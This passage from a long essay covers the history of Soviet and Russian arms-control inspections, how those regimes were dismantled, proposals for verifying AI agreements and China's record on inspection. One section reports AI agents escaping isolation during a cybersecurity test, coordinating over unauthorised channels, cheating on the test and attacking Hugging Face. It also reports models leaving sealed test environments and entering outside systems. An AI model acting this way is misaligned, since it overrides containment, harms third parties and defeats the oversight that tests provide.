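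The American refusal to sign without inspection can't be the whole explanation either. The United States had been demanding inspection since 1946, so something else must have changed for the demand to succeed after forty years. The United States also didn't always want verification. It refused to limit its sea-launched cruise missiles partly on the ground that nobody could verify such limits, while Soviet officers were letting American scientists measure a nuclear-armed one on the Slava. Each side eventually promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear cruise missiles at sea, without inspection.

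### The combination that fits best

The explanations fit different cases:

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic pressure | The INF Treaty; late concessions in START | The seismic stations; the Krasnoyarsk visit |
| Less valuable secrets | Krasnoyarsk; the older chemical weapons; the hidden nerve agents | Limits on mobile missiles; the denials after Pasechnik defected |
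| New thinking | The seismic stations; Stockholm | The biological programme |
| Learning | The test-site measurements; the settlement at Votkinsk | The first offer of January 1986; the biological programme |
| American pressure | Stockholm; the INF Treaty; the end of the radar dispute | The seismic stations |

The Soviet offer of February 1984 to let inspectors watch the destruction of chemical weapons was compatible with the old Soviet rule that inspection should grow in step with disarmament, because the inspectors would only have watched weapons that were about to disappear. The offer therefore didn't need a new explanation, even though none of these four seems to fit it well. The Soviet Union broke with that rule under Gorbachev, when it accepted inspection of military exercises in 1986 and challenge inspection of chemical sites in 1987.

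The cases also differ in who proposed the access. Moscow could control or withdraw most of the access it volunteered. It could have the seismometers switched off, and it decided what visitors saw at Krasnoyarsk and Shikhany. Nearly all the inspections it could not easily refuse began as Western demands, including those for inspections of military exercises and missile bases, measurements at the test site, and challenge inspection in the chemical weapons talks. New thinking and scientific networks seem to explain the voluntary gestures, but binding inspection rights also required another government to insist on them.

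Most likely, the Soviet Union accepted inspections because Gorbachev stopped believing that secrecy about bases and exercises protected the country, just when Washington was making inspection a condition of agreements he wanted. He wanted them partly for economic reasons, increasingly so after 1987. If he had not changed his mind, the Soviet Union would probably have refused the American demand as usual, and without that demand he might have gone on offering tours. Scientists helped persuade him and made some of the early visits possible, and experience made later visits easier to run.

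The biological programme fits this combination better than it fits any single explanation. Its secrecy hid a crime that the leaders were denying, so they could not treat that secrecy as a cover for their officers' incompetence. Western governments did not make anything Gorbachev wanted conditional on an honest account of the programme. Economic need, new thinking and five years of experience with foreign visitors were all present in Moscow in January 1991, but the hosts at Obolensk still kept visitors out of the rooms where they said quarantine rules applied.

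## How the inspection regimes were dismantled

Gorbachev resigned in December 1991, but foreign inspectors went on visiting Russian bases for almost thirty years. Five agreements made up the system at its height, around 2000. The INF Treaty still allowed short-notice visits to former missile sites. START, in force from December 1994, let inspectors into bases for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, and kept American monitors stationed at the factory gate in Votkinsk. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons from the Atlantic to the Urals and allowed inspections of the units that held them. The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, added an annual exchange of data on forces, which NATO had sought unsuccessfully in 1986. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived Eisenhower's proposal and let its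 members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft.

The five never all operated at once. Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, after the agreed thirteen years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation, and the Open Skies Treaty did not enter into force until January 2002. By then the United States had announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which prevented it from building the missile defences it wanted. It left in June 2002. Neither side lost any access, because the ABM Treaty had no inspectors, but Moscow still lists this withdrawal first when it explains what went wrong.

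### Conventional forces, 2007

By 2007, members of the CFE Treaty had destroyed or dismantled 60,000 weapons and vehicles, and the number of troops in the treaty area had fallen from 5.7 million to under three million, according to *Russia Pulls Out Of Key European Arms Treaty* (Humphries, 2007). On 13 July that year, Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation. In a statement passed to the disarmament conference in Geneva, the Foreign Ministry said that Russia would temporarily stop supplying data and would neither host nor conduct inspections (Loshchinin, 2007, *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*).

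The ministry argued that the treaty balanced two alliances, one of which had dissolved while several of its members had joined the other. An updated version, signed in 1999, would have replaced the alliance limits with national ones. Russia had ratified it, but NATO governments had not, because they were waiting for Russia to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Hollis (2007) gives this background in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* and mentions suspicions that Russia was also motivated by the American plan to put missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

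Russia stopped the inspections to put pressure on NATO over other issues. It doesn't seem to have gone back to Moscow's old view that inspectors were spies, since the 1999 version of the treaty, which it wanted in force, would have required more inspections and more data than the original.

Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Kremlin Would Re-Write or Kill CFE Treaty* argued that Russia was putting itself in violation of the treaty, because it allowed a member to withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspension. Hollis suggests that Russia chose suspension because its law let the president suspend such a treaty by himself but not end it. The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia never resumed the inspections, and it formally left the treaty in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it too.

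### Votkinsk, 2009

The last twenty American monitors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. Washington had wanted them to stay, but Moscow refused, according to reports cited in AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quoted a source close to the talks as saying that Russia wanted missile factories left out of the next treaty.

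Moscow complained of unequal access because the Americans could monitor all of Russia's new missiles while Russia had no monitors in the United States, as The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* explained. Russian monitors would have had nothing to watch there because, according to Pacific Forum, the comparable plant in Utah had closed long before. Still, their absence made the American post at Votkinsk look like a one-sided concession.

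Washington had not defended the Votkinsk post very firmly. In the autumn of 2008 the Bush administration sent Moscow a draft treaty that left it out. Paula DeSutter, the administration's senior official for verification, said that the draft limited warheads, not missiles, so there was no need to count every missile Russia produced. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) found her reasoning hard to believe. In Geneva on 21 October 2009, the Obama administration signed an agreement on closing the post. The text appears in a leaked cable, Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009). Democrats told The Washington Times (2009) that Bush had left them no choice, and Republicans blamed Obama.

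Brookings' *The End of START* pointed out that the monitors had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, which are hard to count once they disperse. New START, signed in 2010, replaced the monitors with a duty to report within 48 hours when a missile left a factory, but its inspections at the bases were stricter. Inspectors could count the warheads on an actual missile, whereas START had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes both rules.

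### The INF Treaty, 2019

In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, set out the charge in November 2018. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher. Coats said that Russia had tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 from a mobile one, and had combined the two results to produce a banned weapon. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach that December.

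Russia denied the charge and said that American target missiles and armed drones broke the treaty. It also said that launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The last complaint had some substance. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, although it said that the launchers in Romania were configured differently.

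Inspectors could not investigate any of this because their inspection rights had expired eighteen years earlier. Those rights might not have helped much, because nobody can determine a cruise missile's range by looking at it. The United States stayed away for this reason when the Russian Defence Ministry showed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés in January 2019. Like the tour of the Krasnoyarsk radar, the display could not settle the dispute.

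The United States suspended the INF Treaty at the beginning of February 2019 and left on 2 August. By then, leaving had little effect on verification. It ended only the two sides' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and a commission for settling disputes, whose last meeting in NTI's chronology was in December 2017.

### Open Skies and the Vienna Document

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. It accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad and along the Georgian border, and of refusing a flight over a large exercise in 2019. Russia stayed for another year but asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs of Russia to the United States. It did not get satisfactory promises and left in December 2021. Many European governments thought the American complaints, which concerned only parts of Russia's territory, did not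 justify giving up flights over the rest.

The Vienna Document never formally ended. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine invoked it and asked Russia to explain the troops gathering near the border. The Stockholm negotiators had this situation in mind when they wrote the original rules. Russia did not answer, and it invaded thirteen days later. In 2023 it stopped supplying the yearly data that the document requires.

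### New START, 2020 to 2026

Before the pandemic, inspectors carried out eighteen inspections a year under New START (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*). Both governments agreed to halt them when Covid-19 spread. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused (NTI fact sheet). Russia complained of obstacles to its own inspections in the United States (Daily Sabah, *Nuclear treaty’s expiry signals shift for world powers*). The State Department declared Russia in breach on 31 January 2023. Three weeks later Putin suspended the treaty but promised to keep to its limits.

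Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Putin's government said Western support for Ukraine had made it impossible to admit American inspectors to nuclear sites. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, and Putin claimed that NATO specialists had helped to equip them. A government in that position might reasonably fear, as the Soviets had, that inspectors would help the other side aim, and this fear had more basis in 2023 than in 1987. But Russia had refused to resume inspections months before the strikes, so they can't have been the original reason.

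American estimates of Russia's deployed warheads soon became less certain. The US government's compliance report for 2024 said that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspections had reduced this uncertainty by letting American inspectors choose a missile and look under its nose cone.

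New START had already used its one permitted extension, in 2021. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Russian envoy in Geneva later told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Washington had let the treaty expire because it wanted to be free to expand its arsenal (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). RFE/RL reported that American officials argued a treaty with Russia alone no longer matched the threats they faced.

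### What has replaced it

Very little has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. In August, when the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In October, Kommersant wrote that for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had neither treaties limiting their arsenals nor tacit understandings about them.

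On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and the summaries of it mention no inspections. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, noted in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers had held similar talks since 2010 without tangible results.

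Russia and the United States still tell each other about missile launches in advance and still staff the risk reduction centres that once handled INF notifications, as ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* points out. Neither arrangement gives inspectors access to sites.

Russia also remains a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It finished destroying its declared stockpile, under the watch of international inspectors, in September 2017. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to request a challenge inspection of another, so Russia has been able to remain a member with little risk to its secrets.

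### The dispute over blame

The American account begins with Russian violations: the 9M729 missile, the restrictions on Open Skies flights, and the refusal to readmit inspectors in 2022. The Russian account begins with American withdrawals from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and Open Skies, and also includes NATO enlargement and unequal access at Votkinsk. Most of these events happened, but each government tends to leave out the ones the other cites.

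The United States mostly left treaties that no longer had inspectors or had never had any, with Open Skies as the exception. Russia bears more of the responsibility for the loss of inspections, because it ended most of the access on the ground by suspending the CFE Treaty, refusing to keep the Votkinsk post and then refusing to resume New START visits.

Moscow would answer that inspection was part of a bargain and that Washington had abandoned the rest of it. The argument is strongest on missile defence. Shevardnadze had told his parliament that dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar would save the ABM Treaty, and the United States withdrew from that treaty thirteen years later. The argument has some force for the CFE Treaty, whose limits no longer made sense once Poland and Hungary had joined NATO. It is weak for New START, because in 2022 the United States was still observing the limits and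 offering to receive Russian inspectors.

### What the rollback says about the original turn

If Soviet leaders had come to believe in openness, or had built it into their institutions, inspection should have survived them. If it depended on Gorbachev and his relations with two American presidents, it should have ended soon after 1991. It lasted for quite different lengths of time, depending on the kind of access:

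| Access to Soviet and then Russian territory | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of military exercises | 1987 to the early 2020s | about 35 years |
| Short-notice visits to missile bases | 1988 to 2020, with a gap after START expired | about 30 years |
| Portal monitoring at Votkinsk | 1988 to 2009 | 21 years |
| Open Skies flights | 2002 to 2021 | almost 20 years |
| CFE inspections | 1992 to 2007 | 15 years |
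| International inspection of declared chemical weapons sites | From the late 1990s | Russia is still a member |

The inspections lasted too long to have depended on one leader. Yeltsin kept them going through the Russian army's worst years, when it had more "shame" to hide than in Akhromeyev's time. Putin's record is mixed. He stopped the CFE inspections in 2007, but Russia signed New START three years later, when he was prime minister, and he agreed to extend it in 2021. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the deployments had been "laid bare to the other side" for many years. By then both militaries had officers who had spent their whole careers escorting inspectors or being escorted.

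Yet these habits did not protect the inspections when relations broke down. Russian leaders could end them by decree, and the officers who had grown used to inspectors had no means to prevent this, and perhaps no wish to. The ABM, INF and CFE treaties were also easy to leave, since each let a member withdraw if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

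This counts against the strongest version of the new thinking explanation. A government that thought its safety depended on reassuring its rival would have had most reason to admit inspectors in a crisis, but Russia shut them out in 2022. The theory that its leaders learned from experience fits a little better, if they learned only that they could tolerate inspections in return for something they wanted. The explanation based on the value of secrecy fits the end of inspections rather well. Secrecy about bomber bases mattered little to Moscow in 2010, but a great deal once it was at war with a country that received American intelligence. War is a special case, however, and this explanation doesn't account for Russia's actions in 2007, when it was under no such threat.

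American insistence on inspections had weakened as well. In the 1980s Washington would not sign a treaty without inspectors, but in 2008 it proposed one without the monitors at Votkinsk. In 2025 Putin offered to keep the New START limits without any verification. Heloise Fayet, a French analyst quoted by Daily Sabah, considered the absence of inspectors the main flaw in his proposal. According to Kommersant, however, the United States turned it down because it did not want to limit its own arsenal while China was building up. Putin was offering numerical limits checked by satellite, with no inspectors on the ground, which was close to what Brezhnev had accepted in 1972.

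## Whether similar conditions could arise for AI

Researchers have begun designing inspections for AI before any rival governments have agreed on limits to inspect. The largest AI models come from training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for months in data centres. A run produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model behaves. An agreement might cap the size of these runs, or require safety tests before a company releases a model. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country had, what the chips had been doing, whether the models had passed the tests, and whether anyone could steal the weights.

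### What inspectors would look for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would check that a country had described its declared computing truthfully, and that it had no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and co-authors) sorts possible methods by what they require: little or no access, the host's permission, or special rules on hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) works through three example policy goals. The number of proposals has grown since then, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, one of which contains up to a hundred separate measures.

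The main checks differ a good deal in how ready they are:

| Question | Where inspectors would look | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are there? | Chip factories, stores and data centres | Possible now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Did a training run happen as declared? | The chips, or the cables between them | Designed in outline, mostly unbuilt |
| Is there a hidden data centre? | Satellite images, power supplies, intelligence, whistleblowers | Partly available now |
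| Did the model pass its safety tests? | A laboratory or a jointly guarded data centre | Limited by the quality of the tests |
| Are the weights safe from theft? | The laboratory's systems and staff | No agreed standard of access |

The entry on chips is based on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates physical inspection as usable today. The survey also cites a warning that the most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible.

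Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons.

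Hidden sites would matter more for AI than they did under the INF Treaty, where a missile that went untested soon lost its military value. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb using undeclared facilities, and governments then strengthened the inspection system.

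### Would inspection give away too much?

A large data centre is hard to hide, and governments can track another country's investment in chips and power supplies from outside. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Revealing the locations of civilian data centres should therefore do little harm. Armed forces that rely on AI chips might object to disclosure, and Harack and colleagues suggest moving their chips in containers to undisclosed places, with monitoring equipment attached.

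The contents are a harder problem. An inspector who saw an SS-20 at a missile base could not take it home, and would have needed a missile industry to copy it. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own chips, and a training method may be simple enough for a visiting expert to remember. This sharpens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, because an AI inspection could help a rival copy the host's weapons as well as target them.

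Gorbachev decided that much Soviet secrecy protected incompetence. AI companies also have embarrassing secrets, such as poor security and failed tests, which they could reveal without making a rival stronger. But the same computers and staff hold the methods that put a company ahead, so a leader who wanted to expose the failures would need a way to keep outsiders from learning the methods. The Soviet Union had less of this problem when it exposed disorganised army divisions.

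### Can a check be confined to one fact?

At Votkinsk, the Americans needed one length from CargoScan, and the two sides argued about what else the X-rays would show. Harack and colleagues describe an equivalent for AI, in which no foreign inspector sees the data at all:

1. While the chips work, a security feature in the chip or a device on the network produces a short string of characters for each piece of data, code or model. The string does not reveal the content, but only the same content will match it later.
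2. The host takes the real content to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there compare the content with the strings, so the host cannot substitute a harmless model.
4. They run the agreed tests, including some that the host has not seen.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading chips already have suitable security features, but each side must trust the chips. Engineers can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a foreign government could reasonably suspect a hidden function. Devices on the network could use older, simpler chips that both sides could make together. Engineers might develop these devices in months, though nobody knows what it would cost to install them widely. The neutral data centre is still only a proposal.

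Another method is for inspectors to estimate how much computing a site could have done and subtract what the host can prove it did. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that in practice they achieve 40 percent of this. In 100 days they can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the host can account for 3.1 × 10²⁵, only about 0.4 × 10²⁵ remain, so a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations could not have taken place there. But if the host's engineers had secretly raised the efficiency to 55 percent, the site could have done about 4.8 × 10²⁵, leaving about 1.7 × 10²⁵ unaccounted for, which is enough for the forbidden run.

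The numbers are invented, but Baker and colleagues list estimating achievable efficiency as an open problem. They also propose power meters, network taps, interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, so that a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. The methods that rely on people could start almost immediately. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. Many of those have never been built or tested against a determined opponent.

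Even a perfect check of this kind would show only what a country had run, not whether it was dangerous. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that test results reveal much about how a model will behave outside the test. Nobody has found a measurement that identifies a dangerous model as reliably as the length of one stage identified an SS-20, so a treaty could limit chips and computing with much more confidence than it could limit what models do.

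### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that its models had left sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems.

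OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They handed much of the analysis to other AI agents because there was so much material, and admitted that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Future inspectors may well face the same difficulty, since they would have to read the output of machines that write faster than people can.

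After Chernobyl, governments wrote two international conventions in five months, but the official response to the 2026 incidents has so far been mostly domestic. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control".

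Baker and colleagues thought that a severe AI incident could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. The July attack was much milder, but it did affect an argument about access. The Politburo records don't show that Chernobyl had even that effect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing AI development, and his plan begins with outside evaluators. His other reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government in July to prepare to control the pace of such research through international coordination.

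### The promise of embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It proposed three steps, which The Indian Express quotes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each company would give a team of embedded evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, with government help where the law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

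Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back the results, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading chips, opposed a common pace. He said that a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported.

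Gorbachev also promised access in general terms first, and left his negotiators to argue over the details. The AI companies' details came within ten weeks:

| Subject | Promised in September | OpenAI's terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Access like an employee's | Apollo, one of the assessors, can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Access like an employee's | No assessor can read the company's internal chat |
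| Publication | Amodei: no editorial control; OpenAI: "editorial independence" | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Duration | Amodei: ongoing | Four months for Apollo's team of six |

OpenAI announced these arrangements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the restrictions on staff and messages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen their access over time. Depending on the assessment, that access can already include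 unreleased models, source code and training data.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

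The companies' employees may prove as important as the contracts, because interviews and whistleblowers are the inspection methods closest to being ready, and both depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

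None of this is intrusive inspection in the sense used for the Soviet cases, because although the assessors will see secrets, each company agreed to the terms and could refuse to renew them. The Kazakhstan seismic stations were a similar arrangement, yet they got a secretive host used to having foreigners nearby. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one, so a modest start is normal.

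The bigger difference is who is offering access. Gorbachev could order his generals to admit American officers, while Amodei and Altman can open only their own companies. President Trump, who could negotiate for the country, has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei's ideas also differ from Gorbachev's new thinking, since Amodei wants a slowdown that does not let China overtake the United States and supports keeping advanced chips from China.

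### Private secrets and equal access

In 1987, the US government gave up suspect-site inspection, partly to keep Soviet inspectors off private property. The treaty could still be useful because the missiles were on government bases. But an AI agreement that exempted private property would leave out the leading American laboratories.

The companies' dealings with friendly evaluators suggest how they might receive foreign inspectors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. Safeguards under discussion included company escorts and a ban on working inside two laboratories at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide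 what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Both companies were negotiating with people they had chosen, mostly from small nonprofits, and inspectors working for a rival government would alarm them much more.

Governments have overcome this kind of objection before. International inspectors regularly visit commercial nuclear plants, and Soviet inspectors spent years outside a private missile factory in Utah. But the nuclear inspectors mainly measure material, and the Soviet team measured the outside of large cargo, so neither needed to know how a company's best product worked.

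Equal access would also carry unequal risks, as it did in the Cold War, because the country with the better models has more to lose from each visit. A government that demands inspection because it expects a refusal may therefore find it very awkward if the other side accepts. Moscow accepted nearly all of its binding inspections because they were a condition of agreements it wanted, but no government has yet made inspection a condition of an AI agreement that another government wants.

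### Does the comparison fail?

Sceptics have a good technical argument that AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors under the INF Treaty relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nothing similar can yet detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers who study the inside of models have not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Counting chips would not be enough either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that if an agreement controlled only computing, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Inspectors can't measure ideas as they measured missile canisters, so proponents of an agreement would also have to restrict research and check that scientists complied.

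Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful, but they also set out a pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never significantly restrained a military technology that was strategically important and had no substitute. The INF Treaty fits that reading because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important as many people in the industry expect, a government that gave up some of it would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

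The technical counterargument is that AI depends on physical hardware. Training a leading model takes scarce chips, a great deal of power and months of work, so an inspector can count the chips even if nobody can yet measure the danger. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could let others check compliance without exposing state or company secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo) makes a similar case, pointing to what verification did for nuclear agreements. Most of these tools have yet to be built. The argument is convincing for large training runs in data centres, but much less so for research or AI inside weapons.

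The historical argument is harder to answer, but it may assume a stricter agreement than is necessary. An agreement that only slowed the largest training runs, or required tests before release, would not require either side to give up AI. Such a limit would be closer to the 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear tests than to the abolition of a class of missiles. It would become less useful as better algorithms allowed smaller runs to achieve more.

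AI inspections could depend on whether the tools are ready in time. Amodei warned in September that sufficiently powerful AI agents with the wrong aims might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, while Harack and colleagues expect the inspection tools to take a few years. Gorbachev changed policy with little warning to the Americans, but satellites, tape measures and X-ray machines already existed. If two governments agreed to limit AI next year, their inspectors could count chips and interview staff, but would have to take much of the rest on trust. Baker therefore recommends starting now with a small, incomplete system, with legal powers that would let governments extend it quickly once they wanted to.

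## Whether China could make a comparable turn

Chinese companies are the main competitors of the leading American AI laboratories, so an agreement to limit training runs would achieve little without China. The Chinese government has accepted more foreign inspection than it is known for. But the inspectors have mostly come from international bodies and visited sites that China itself had declared, and China has never let a rival count its nuclear weapons.

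### China's record on inspection

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original member in April 1997. It declared former production plants but no stockpile, and international inspectors have since visited its chemical industry several hundred times. China also benefits directly from the convention, which requires Japan to destroy, under international supervision, the large numbers of chemical shells its army left in China in 1945. The Chinese government has been warier of challenge inspections. When it joined, it declared that nobody should abuse them or use them to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons.

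This wariness comes partly from an incident in the summer of 1993, when the United States claimed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks at sea, the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi inspectors with American advisers searched it and found none of the chemicals. The United States did not apologise. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that a stronger state can make an accusation based on secret intelligence, obtain a search, and face no consequences if it is wrong.

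As one of the five recognised nuclear powers, China does not have to accept international nuclear inspections. Under a voluntary agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 1989, it lists civilian facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. China can take a facility off the list. It also used to publish the size of its civilian plutonium stock every year, but stopped after the 2016 figures.

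The closest Chinese equivalent to the Stockholm agreement is a 1997 treaty with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which grew out of talks with the Soviet Union in its last years. It limits forces within 100 kilometres of China's borders with those states, and the parties exchange data and inspect one another's troops. Chinese officers therefore have long experience of receiving foreign military inspectors, though not American ones. The treaty does not cover nuclear missile forces.

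In the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, which ended in 1996, Chinese negotiators accepted on-site inspections but tried to make them hard to start. They objected to inspections based on national technical means, such as a state's own satellites and sensors, because few states had them and China associated them with spying. They also wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council to approve each inspection, while Washington wanted approval to be easier. The final text requires 30 votes. It allows evidence from national technical means, but only if states gathered it in line with international law. China signed in September 1996, two months after its last test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has not entered into force, so nobody has been able to request an inspection under it.

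China discloses the least about its nuclear forces and has never published the number of its warheads. The Pentagon estimated the total at just over 600 in 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos that Beijing had not announced. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

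### Secrecy and a small arsenal

Chinese strategists have long argued that a country with few nuclear weapons needs secrecy to protect them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can destroy 95 percent of the missiles it has located. A country with 20 missiles would keep one on average if the attacker had located them all, and ten or eleven if it had located only half. A country with 400 missiles would keep about 20 even if the attacker had located every one.

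The Soviet Union made this argument from weakness in the 1950s, and it fitted China well in the 1990s, when only about 20 of its missiles could reach most of the United States. The argument becomes weaker as China's arsenal grows. But the Soviet Union kept refusing most inspections for more than a decade after it reached parity, so a larger arsenal would not in itself give Beijing a reason to become more open. Chinese planners may also think that better American sensors and missile defences have offset part of the arsenal's growth.

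### What Chinese specialists learned abroad

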